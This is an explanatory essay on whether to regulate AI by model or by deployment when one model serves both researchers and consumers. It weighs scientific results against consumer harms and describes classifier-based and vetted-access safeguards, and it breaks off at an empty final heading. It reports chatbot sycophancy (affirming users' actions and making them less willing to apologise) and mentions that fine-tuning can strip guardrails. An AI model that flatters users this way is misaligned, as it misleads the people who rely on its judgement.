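# Regulating AI by model or by deployment when one system serves both science and consumers

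## One AI model behind research tools and consumer products

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The largest now serve both scientists and consumers. One current example is Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026. Individuals can use it through the company's paid chatbot subscriptions, and the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, promotes it for scientific research, coding and finance. Vetted biomedical and cybersecurity organisations can use it with looser restrictions under the name Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), calls the pair "the same underlying model".

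Anthropic recommends a different model for most everyday work, so Fable is not quite the typical consumer's chatbot. OpenAI more openly markets one model to both scientists and consumers. Its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* presents a model for paying ChatGPT subscribers and advertises it for analyzing scientific data, finding a pediatrician and hunting for an apartment.

Using one model for both research tools and consumer products raises a moral question and a legal one. Suppose a model helps researchers find new medicines but harms some of the people who talk to it for companionship. May its developer defend it by arguing that the medicines outweigh the harm? And should the law regulate the model, the company that develops it, or each use? The answers are connected because both depend partly on whether the benefit and harm can be separated. If they can't, it is tempting to weigh them together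 and regulate them together, but much less so if the company can remove much of the harm and keep the medicines.

### Model, system and deployment

Both questions need firmer words than everyday usage supplies. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, went looking for an agreed meaning of "AI model" and "AI system". They screened 896 academic papers, of which they kept 37, and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. The boundary between the two terms turned out to be ambiguous and inconsistent. Definitions of systems outnumbered definitions of models by 83 to 43, and many of the official ones descend from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, whose own usage has drifted. In 2019 the OECD used "model" for a representation of the world outside the system. By 2024 a single OECD document used it for a component, a representation,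 a mapping from inputs to outputs, and more. (The academic search covered only work in English, so other traditions may draw the line better.)

Companies also use "model" and "system" inconsistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but switched to "system cards" from GPT-4 onward. Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering.

Sun and colleagues propose that, for today's neural networks, an AI model consists of the trained parameters and their architecture. The parameters are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts to improve the outputs. The architecture specifies how to combine those numbers with an input to compute an output. A model defined this way cannot receive a message or send a reply on its own. They define an AI system, such as ChatGPT, as one or more models plus an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration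 that connects these to any other components.

Sun and colleagues treat a component as part of the model if it is made of trained parameters. This excludes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a company places ahead of each conversation, and any database in which the system looks things up. It includes a small trained add-on called an adapter, which modifies the model's parameters and does nothing alone. Filters that screen questions or answers are harder to classify. A list of banned words is plainly outside the model, but a filter can have trained parameters of its own. Sun and colleagues count such filters as part of a model in some cases, then later class filters and guardrails as system components. A trained filter is probably best understood as a second, smaller model inside the same system.

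In these terms, Fable and Mythos are one model inside two systems, insofar as their safeguards sit outside the model's parameters. Even this is a simplification, because when Fable's safeguards flag a biology question, Anthropic's own applications pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 5. A person who has selected Fable may therefore be reading another model's answer.

A deployment is a system offered to a particular group of users for particular purposes, so a model's parameters alone do not determine it. A homework helper for schoolchildren and a drafting tool for lawyers could share a model, and even most of their software, and still be two deployments. Claude Science, an app that connects scientific databases, software and computing power, is a deployment for researchers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workbench for the lab* (2026), it runs the Claude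 models already on sale and has no special model of its own.

Deployments for science and for consumers overlap. Anthropic offers Claude Science on the same subscriptions that individuals buy for the chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* (2026) announced a free writing workspace for scientists, open to anyone with a personal ChatGPT account. People also do a good deal of science in the ordinary chatbot. OpenAI counts about 1.3 million people a week who discuss advanced science topics on ChatGPT, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils Prism, a GPT-5.2 powered workspace for scientists*, though "discuss" could include students revising for exams as well as working chemists. Still, a rule that treated ChatGPT as purely a consumer product would also apply to some researchers.

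### General-purpose and task-specific models

Until about 2020, the definitions that Sun and colleagues collected mostly described models built for one kind of task. The term "foundation model" appeared in 2021 for models that developers train on very large amounts of data and can then adapt to many tasks. The EU's AI Act later used the term "general-purpose" for models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".

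Biology still depends on task-specific models. OpenFold3 predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, and Evo 2 works on DNA sequences. Neither is useful as an AI companion. Scientists increasingly use such models together with general-purpose ones. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that can draw on both. General-purpose models can also improve the specialised ones. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2, rewrote low-level code for seven open-source biology models and made them run up to 2.5 times faster with identical outputs.

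When a general-purpose model plans an experiment and a protein model predicts the structures, part of the benefit comes from software that has no consumer use. This makes it harder to credit scientific benefits to a chatbot's model. The protein model's share is hard to estimate in general and will vary from one result to the next.

### From training to the user

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the AI industry into seven stages. Chip makers, cloud computing companies and data suppliers come before the model developer; application deployers, enabling platforms and end users come after. The questions here mostly concern what happens between the developer and the user.

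The developer's choices of training data, architecture and amount of computation shape the model's parameters, and companies further along the chain cannot easily undo those choices. A 2023 case that Sun and colleagues discuss shows the difficulty. Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, in part because of the personal data OpenAI had used to train the model behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures and new rights for users. These measures changed the product, but the company did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated any personal data from the earlier training.

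The model is then adapted through further training, or fine-tuning, which changes its parameters so that it follows instructions, refuses some requests and responds in a certain manner. The developer usually does most of this, but other companies can also fine-tune the model if the developer publishes the parameters or sells fine-tuning as a service. The developer then shares control of the model's behaviour with those companies.

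Turning a model into a product requires someone to write the system prompt, choose the filters, decide whether the system remembers past conversations, set an age limit and work out what happens when a user seems to be in distress. OpenAI does all this for ChatGPT. In other cases, a separate company does it and pays to use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The two companies may then each control part of even a small feature. For instance, Anthropic's own applications mostly reroute flagged questions automatically, while its API customers have to configure the rerouting themselves.

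A Shanghai court had to decide who was responsible for what when one company made the model and others built the product. AlienChat, a Chinese companion app built on another company's language model, produced sexually explicit conversations at scale. Its two developers argued that this ability was inherent in the model and that they had merely exposed it. The court looked at what the developers themselves had done, which was to modify the system prompt, configure the safety constraints and design the interaction. In September 2025 it convicted both of producing obscene materials for profit, and they appealed. Sun and colleagues think the court's reasoning matches their definitions, since the developers had changed the system's behaviour without touching the model. The case shows that a capability in the model's parameters and a product that draws it out every day are separate matters for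 which different people may be responsible, though it does not show that the model's maker could have done nothing.

The user comes last and controls the input. Users cannot normally alter the parameters, but they choose the purpose, often while typing, and can change it in the next message.

### Where a rule can attach

Lawmakers in US states introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. Sorting these bills by what triggers a legal duty is more useful than calling them all "AI legislation", as the press does.

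A model-level rule depends on properties of the model. A law might require developers to test every model above a certain size for its ability to help make biological weapons, whether the model is used in a laboratory or a toy. An entity-based rule depends on features of the company. Any firm that spends more than a set sum on AI research might have to publish its safety procedures, however many models it has. A deployment-level rule depends on what a system does, and for whom or to whom. Illinois's law against discriminatory AI in hiring applies when an employer uses a model to sort job applicants, but not when someone uses the same model to plan a holiday.

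Model-level rules need some way of picking out the models they cover, and a common one is a training compute threshold. It counts the arithmetic that went into training, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. For a standard language model, a rule of thumb puts the total at six operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

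training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would not cover this model. Doubling the training text would raise the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the rule would then apply.

Training compute is an attractive basis for regulation because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a regulator can check it against records, without anyone having to predict the model's uses. But it is only a proxy for what the model can do, which is what legislators care about. Sun and colleagues point to a weakness when companies modify existing models. European Commission guidelines suggest that a modification may create a new model if it uses a third of the original training compute, yet light fine-tuning can change behaviour sharply, even bypassing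 safety guardrails, while a much larger update may change little. A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training runs grow.

Curl and Rozenshtein list several design factors, including that interventions further upstream are blunter. A restriction on the model affects every product built from it, including those that raised no concern. A restriction on one deployment leaves the others unaffected, which is an advantage if the fault lies in that product but a serious gap if it lies in the model's parameters.

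### Why laws for single-purpose products fit badly

Much product law starts from a product's intended purpose, which is the use its provider declares. The maker of a blood glucose meter, for example, declares that it measures blood sugar. A sectoral regulator, which oversees one field such as medical devices, can then assess whether the meter does so accurately and safely enough for the patients who rely on it. The regulator uses the intended purpose to decide which tests to require, which users to consider and which benefits to weigh against the risks.

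A general-purpose model has no fixed list of purposes to start from. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, reproduced by openparliament.ca, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, said that nobody can count all the uses of a tool like ChatGPT. Harris said that regulating such a model one application at a time would be a losing game of whac-a-mole. (Harris also described ChatGPT as "one system, one model", which suggests how easily specialists conflate the two terms.) The developer may not know all the model's uses either. By 2023, some published definitions of general-purpose systems already allowed for tasks that nobody had specifically trained them to do.

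Regulators also learn little from a declared purpose as broad as "assistant". Users decide what the system is for, and one conversation can move from a chemistry problem to a medical worry to loneliness, which the law might otherwise assign to different authorities or to none. A medical regulator can examine a diagnostic app, and a consumer protection authority can examine a companion chatbot. But if both products run on the same model, a fault in its parameters may appear in each, and neither authority is responsible for the model itself. Correcting the fault in the model can also affect other products, because a model retrained to avoid a subject for the sake of one product's users may avoid it in the others too.

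Harris called rules on models and rules on applications complementary. In the testimony, the most extreme risks require the law to regulate the model directly, while rules on applications cover others. The hard part is deciding which risks belong where, and Harris asserted that division more than demonstrated it. The cases above suggest that each harm has to be assigned separately. Personal data absorbed in training goes wherever the model's parameters go, so that risk seems to call for rules on the model. AlienChat's developers wrote their own system prompt, so responsibility for it seems to fall under rules on applications.

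## Evidence on benefits to science and harms to consumers

Developers can now cite scientific results that would have seemed implausible a year ago. The evidence on consumers is more uneven. Researchers have run some good experiments, but many studies test only chatbots' answers and don't follow the people who might act on them.

### What general-purpose models have done for science

The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in pure mathematics dating from 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's general-purpose AI, and released it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis concerns where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, and knowing this helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

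The proof is correct. Lean's users certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separately written programs had checked the reasoning. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran further checks and found no errors, as he reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

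Alpöge gives Claude much of the credit. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge describes planning to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guiding the work towards the matching setting for the real problem. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

The proof's value is harder to judge. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and hundreds of papers and books already explore its consequences. Those consequences no longer rest on an assumption, which is a real gain. But mathematicians also hoped that a proof would bring ideas they could use elsewhere, and four days after the release Williams thought it was impossible to tell whether this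 one does. Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written a draft proof of about 900 pages without AI, though Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready. If that proof turns out to work, Claude will have brought the result forward by less than it now seems.

The attack on HAWK has more practical use. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer verify that a message or website is authentic. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers. Its security depended on lattices, which are regular grids of points in very high-dimensional space. To break it, an attacker would have to recognise that two lattices were the same shape seen in different ways. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but did not know whether anyone could.

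Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations, found an attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK. According to Anthropic, finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project management advice. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but restoring the intended security would require doubling the key size, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. Its designers withdrew it from the competition.

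Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the benefit was keeping a weak scheme from becoming a standard. Humans might have found the weakness soon anyway. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thinks only one modest step was missing. A human reached similar results later that week, though the coincidence may be less striking than it looks, because an attack is easier to find when you know one exists. Still, the model probably saved cryptographers months rather than decades.

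Any estimate of the time saved should subtract the time spent checking. In the same project, Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. The model took a week to do this, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack worked.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to what an ordinary researcher gets from a product on general sale than the case of a mathematician at Anthropic and a restricted model. The team collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics and gave them to five off-the-shelf AI agents, which are models with tools such as web search and code execution. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. One problem requires the solver to find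 a paper about a black hole in five-dimensional spacetime, rework its equations for four dimensions and solve them numerically. This took one of the paper's own authors about a day.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI also sells to ChatGPT subscribers, solved 49 of the 50 for $116 in total, or about $2.30 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the weakest agent, built on the open model GLM 5.3, solved 21. The experts traced several other apparent mistakes by Astra to errors in their own solutions. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once, so a repeat could shift the scores a little. Some experts had used AI while preparing their solutions, so there is a small chance that answers had leaked.

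Chandra and colleagues report that agents can now solve "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend a known result. They report no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by autonomous agents so far. In their experience, agents choose problems poorly and are bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when stuck. They also see a drawback, because supervisors used to give turn-the-crank problems to beginners as a first piece of original research, and an agent can now produce the answer for the price of a coffee.

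The enzyme discovery is the most doubtful of the four cases. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude agents had identified a previously unknown enzyme system in the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company compared the system's layout to that of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing method. But its function is unknown, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

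For many biologists, the discovery is finding out what a genetic pattern does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review report that 950 agents worked for 21 hours and flagged a repeating pattern around an already known enzyme. One biologist replied in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen then said that his team had already found this pattern. He had regularly discussed his work with Claude and wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations, which the company denies. Even if Anthropic is right on every disputed point, it has only a promising lead, and human scientists do all the laboratory work needed to follow it up.

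### Results that belong to other models

People who defend chatbots by citing "what AI does for science" often have other software in mind. The best-known example is probably AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which does not depend on chatbots. Neither does the software used in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists who used it detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. That is stronger evidence of a benefit to patients than anything in the four cases above, but it is not evidence of the value of a model that also runs a companion app.

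In an interview with Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Jonah Cool similarly distinguished general agents from AlphaFold. He called AlphaFold's achievement "incredible" but described general agents as a way to help research teams with their daily work.

General-purpose and specialised models sometimes contribute to the same result. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes using Claude to design minibinders, small proteins that bind tightly to a target protein, as many medicines do. Specialised models could already design such proteins, but experts generally had to spend days or weeks running them. Claude took over much of that work. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, Anthropic gave Claude instructions of roughly 16,000 words, up to 12,500 hours on powerful Nvidia chips, and established design tools such as RFdiffusion and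 ProteinMPNN. Claude deserves credit for the expert time it replaced, which could be very valuable to a laboratory without such experts, but the ability to design a protein came largely from the specialised tools.

### Experiments on loneliness and dependence

Randomised experiments provide the best evidence on consumers, because chance decides who uses the chatbot and the groups should otherwise be alike. Short experiments on loneliness mostly favour the chatbot. Ben Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes a series of them from the *Journal of Consumer Research*. In one, participants spent 15 minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Both kinds of conversation reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while the other two activities did not reduce it. In another, people assigned to talk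 to GPT-4 reported less loneliness on most days of a week than people who did as they pleased. Talking to GPT-4 also did better than writing a journal.

Tappin criticises some of the design and analysis, and points out that none of the experiments compared the chatbot with time spent with friends or family. The experiments also lasted a week at most, while the worry about dependence concerns months of use.

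Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less with other people. The trial can't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because participants chose how long to talk, and those who were getting lonelier may have talked more. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned only the type of chatbot (text or voice) and the type of conversation. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one for four weeks is worse than not using one.

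Dependence on AI is a plausible harm to consumers, but its size will remain unknown until researchers assign some people to much heavier use than others or pay regular users to stop for a few months.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, flatter them or approve of whatever they have done. Cheng and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *Science*, found that chatbots from mid-2025 affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also ran experiments in which people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one were afterwards more convinced that they were right and less inclined to apologise.

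Tappin accepts the experiments but objects to reading them as proof that sycophantic AI harms people. The humans behind the 49% figure were mostly strangers on Reddit or advice columnists, and a spouse or close friend may well flatter more. In one experiment, the instructions told the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, and few people have a confidant who does that. It is also debatable whether being less willing to apologise counts as harm, since some participants were presumably in the right.

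The experiments show that a more flattering chatbot shifts how people judge their own conflicts. This finding may be more useful to regulators than a verdict on chatbots in general, because developers can change how much a chatbot flatters.

### Health advice

Tests of health advice are weaker evidence of harm, because they grade answers without measuring what patients do with them. The test that drew the most attention in 2026 was by Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues, published in *BMJ Open*. They asked five popular chatbots ten questions in each of five areas (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), and two experts rated the 250 answers. The experts judged 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic (HealthDay, 2026).

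Chatbots gave inaccurate answers to half of the medical questions in a test by Tiller's team. AONL's *Study shows AI chatbots give inaccurate medical information half of the time* explains that the team designed the questions to push the models towards misinformation, so the result doesn't measure how often chatbots get medical questions wrong in general. HealthDay reports that the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where bad advice could do the most damage, and worse on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The team ran the test in February 2025, on models that are now nearly two years old.

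Later, smaller tests had mixed results. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* found inaccurate or misleading content in eight of 44 answers about a wrist injury. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and the reviewers judged none of the answers potentially harmful. Invented references have been more persistent. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that ChatGPT-5.2 made up between 18.2% and 50% of the references it gave when asked about the skin condition rosacea. The same paper cites Draelos and colleagues, who tested somewhat older models on the kinds of questions patients ask when they want medical advice and rated between 5% and 13% of answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot.

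These tests were not designed to measure how often people act on a chatbot's advice or where else they would have gone for it. Without that information, we can't judge whether one unsafe answer in every ten or twenty is as alarming from a chatbot as it would be from a doctor.

### Users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The service then had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

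This figure measures prevalence, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made any of its 1.2 million suicidal users worse. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal, and some people in distress seek out a chatbot because it is free and available at any hour. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know how similar people fare without the chatbot.

The count itself is also shaky, because these states are rare among users. Imagine a million users, of whom 1,500 really are in crisis. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. More than 40% of the flagged users would be false alarms, even though the detector sounds excellent. (These error rates are invented, to show the effect.)

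The figure is still useful because, with so many vulnerable people talking to one company's product, even a small average effect would matter. If conversations with ChatGPT helped or harmed just 1% of those 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people. The estimate is a good reason to study what happens to these users, and to take care with them in the meantime, but critics can't use it as a count of people the product has harmed.

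### What the chatbot replaces

Much of the disagreement about consumer harm comes down to a question Tappin thinks people should always ask: "compared to what?" The effect of using a chatbot is the difference between what happens to a person who uses it and what would have happened to them otherwise, which researchers call the counterfactual. A different counterfactual can change the size of the effect and even turn a benefit into a harm. A fifteen-year-old who talks to a chatbot at one in the morning might otherwise be asleep, messaging a friend, or lying awake feeling miserable. The same conversation could be bad for the teenager in the first two cases and good in the third.

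This applies to the evidence of benefits just as much. Therabot is a chatbot that experts fine-tuned for mental health treatment. In a four-week randomised trial, it reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, which is as encouraging a result as any in this field. But the control group was on a waiting list, and there is some evidence that waiting for treatment makes people feel worse. Compared with a human therapist or a support group, Therabot might have looked less impressive. On the other hand, therapists are scarce, and for some patients months of waiting is the real alternative. (Therabot is also a special deployment for people with clinical symptoms, so its success does not carry over to a general chatbot or a companion app.)

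Consumers also use chatbots to find things out, and here too the measured benefit depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Tappin describes experiments on US crime rates and vaccine safety in which people explored a topic with ChatGPT, searched the internet or did neither. Both the chatbot and the search left people better informed than doing neither, with no detectable difference between them. A later British study found the same pattern with more topics and better chatbots. Results were mixed when chatbots were compared with material written by experts, such as World Health Organization reports, and chatbots sometimes did worse. Most of these experiments used older versions of ChatGPT, so they may well understate what current chatbots can do.

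Chatbots seem to help people who would otherwise have nobody to talk to or nothing to read, and may hurt people whom they draw away from friends, sleep or good advice. Nobody knows how many users belong to each group. An average across all users could hide serious harm to a minority or a large benefit to the most isolated.

Tappin would like researchers to find out what chatbots replace before arguing about whether they are harmful. Similar work on social media used time-use diaries and experiments in which people gave up their accounts. This will get harder for chatbots as more people adopt them, because the alternatives change too. For example, a friend you might have called could be busy talking to a chatbot.

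This argument can excuse a developer only up to a point. If a company could cheaply make its chatbot less flattering, the fact that some users' friends flatter them more is a poor defence. The product should then be compared with a safer version of itself, and the sycophancy experiments used roughly the right control group for that comparison.

### Why the two sides are hard to add

In any attempt to weigh the benefits against the harms, the physics calculations would be the easy part. If a day of an expert's time costs $500, the 49 problems that Astra solved were worth up to about $25,000, and the computing cost $116. The Riemann hypothesis and a lower score on a loneliness questionnaire have no such price. Health economists can compare different illnesses by counting years of life adjusted for quality, but there is no accepted way to put a theorem on that scale.

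The gains and losses also fall on different people. Mathematicians gain from the proof, and future internet users gain from HAWK's withdrawal. A user who becomes dependent on a chatbot gets little or nothing from either. Adding the gains and losses into a single total would hide the moral question of whether a benefit to one person can make up for harm to another.

The benefits and harms are also uncertain in different ways. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as certain as anything can be, but its value to anyone outside mathematics is a guess about the future. When a consumer dies, the death is not in doubt, but the family and the company often dispute in court what part the chatbot played.

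Neither the 
reported scientific benefits nor the reported consumer harms are a fair sample. Companies announce their successes and have little reason to publish the weeks in which hundreds of agents found nothing. Journalists report the most disturbing conversations, and few people write to a newspaper because a chatbot cheered them up. With the figures available now, the total could be positive or negative depending on how much value one assigns to a theorem and what one assumes a lonely user would have done without the chatbot.

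## How one model is given different safeguards for different users

A company can serve both a virologist and a fifteen-year-old with one model by applying different instructions, filters and access rules to each, most of which it can change within days or weeks. The better these safeguards work, the more harm the company can prevent in one group of users without taking anything useful from the other.

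### From one set of parameters to several products

Some safeguards, such as the refusals a model learns in fine-tuning, are part of its parameters, so they apply to everyone who uses those parameters. To give biologists different safeguards of this kind, the developer has to train and maintain a second version of the model.

Developers can change other parts of an AI system while keeping the model's parameters the same. The easiest part to change is the system prompt, which can instruct the model to tutor children patiently in one product and to give pharmacologists short technical answers in another. But models don't always follow instructions, so developers want more reliable safeguards for the most dangerous subjects.

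These safeguards mostly rely on classifiers, which are smaller AI models that read the user's request, the main model's answer or both to detect forbidden material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised one without having to change the main model. Its staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block or allow, and consulted experts on the changes. They then used the rules to make new training examples, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests.

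No classifier sorts every request correctly, so the developer has to choose which mistakes it would rather make. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the "safety margin". A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more harmless requests from students and doctors.

When a classifier blocks a request, the product can refuse it or route it to a weaker model. Routing is less disruptive to users, since the weaker model may answer most questions well.

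The developer can also tie these settings to the person or organisation using the account. It can verify a customer's identity and relax one filter for that customer. It can estimate a user's age and apply stricter settings to children. It can also offer the model only to customers it has approved. These measures all depend on knowing who is typing, which the developer often doesn't know.

### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

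Anthropic used most of these methods in 2026, starting with the least targeted. In April it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend against cyberattacks or maintain critical software. The company thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Restricting the whole model also excluded astronomers and historians, because other people might misuse its hacking abilities.

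On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5 was for the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competitor. If a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice. Mythos 5 didn't have the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic also planned a third arrangement for selected biologists, with the cybersecurity classifiers but without the biology and chemistry ones.

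The biology filter was very broad, and one of Anthropic's own tests helps explain why. Gene therapies often use a harmless virus to carry a gene into a patient's cells. In the test, models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models without explicit training for the task. This skill could help researchers design a treatment, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. A filter can't allow only the beneficial uses, because it has to judge each request by its wording and context, and a malicious expert can make a request look like ordinary research.

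Three days into this arrangement, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, it says, it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A company that can spend several weeks reviewing a hospital's application still can't check every user's citizenship in an evening. Fable returned on 1 July, so American users lost access to it for almost three weeks because of an order that applied only to foreign nationals.

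Since then, Anthropic has mostly narrowed the filters and added levels of access. In August it retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to allow more everyday medical and educational questions. This is perhaps the clearest example of separation, because people got a more useful product without a new model. Fable 5.1, released in September, could look for vulnerabilities in software but still could not write the code to exploit them. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security teams, while the general models continued to block most cybersecurity work. The current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keep the same division. Biologists and security teams apply for Mythos through separate programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

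### Vetted biologists and teenagers at OpenAI

OpenAI has an arrangement for biologists that resembles Anthropic's. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lets organisations apply to use the company's main models for legitimate work in the life sciences. Applicants must give extra information about themselves and their intended work. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have contracts with OpenAI.

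OpenAI went further for its most capable biology product and changed the model. GPT-Rosalind is fine-tuned for biochemistry, genomics and protein engineering, and its first customers included Amgen and Moderna, as The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* reports. To get access, an organisation had to be working to improve human health, doing legitimate life sciences research and maintaining strong security and governance controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to use it since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

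Fine-tuning has an advantage over filtering, because ChatGPT lacks any skill that GPT-Rosalind gained from its extra training and so needs no filter to block it. However, OpenAI has another model to test and update, and much of GPT-Rosalind's ability presumably comes from general training that ChatGPT's models share.

Vetting institutions suits large drug companies, which have security departments and lawyers to handle the paperwork. A graduate student with an unusual idea or a small laboratory in Nairobi will find it harder. In September only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit others. A scientific career also doesn't prove good intentions. That same month, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support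 the development of biological weapons. So vetting can't replace monitoring customers after they are admitted, and Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for that purpose.

Biologists will put up with some paperwork to have safeguards removed, but few teenagers will volunteer for stricter ones. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in January 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would estimate users' ages from signals such as their stated age, how long they had had an account and the times of day they were active. If the estimate was under 18 or inconclusive, ChatGPT applied settings that reduced exposure to graphic violence and to sexual, romantic or violent role play, among other things. Adults wrongly given these settings could prove their age, for instance with a selfie.

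These protections barely hinder scientific work. A chemist whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager loses access to some role play until a selfie confirms their age, but can carry on with the chemistry in the meantime. Mistaking a teenager for an adult is more worrying. And even a correct guess about age doesn't guarantee protection. OpenAI conceded in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer, and a lonely teenager may well have long conversations.

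### What scientists lose

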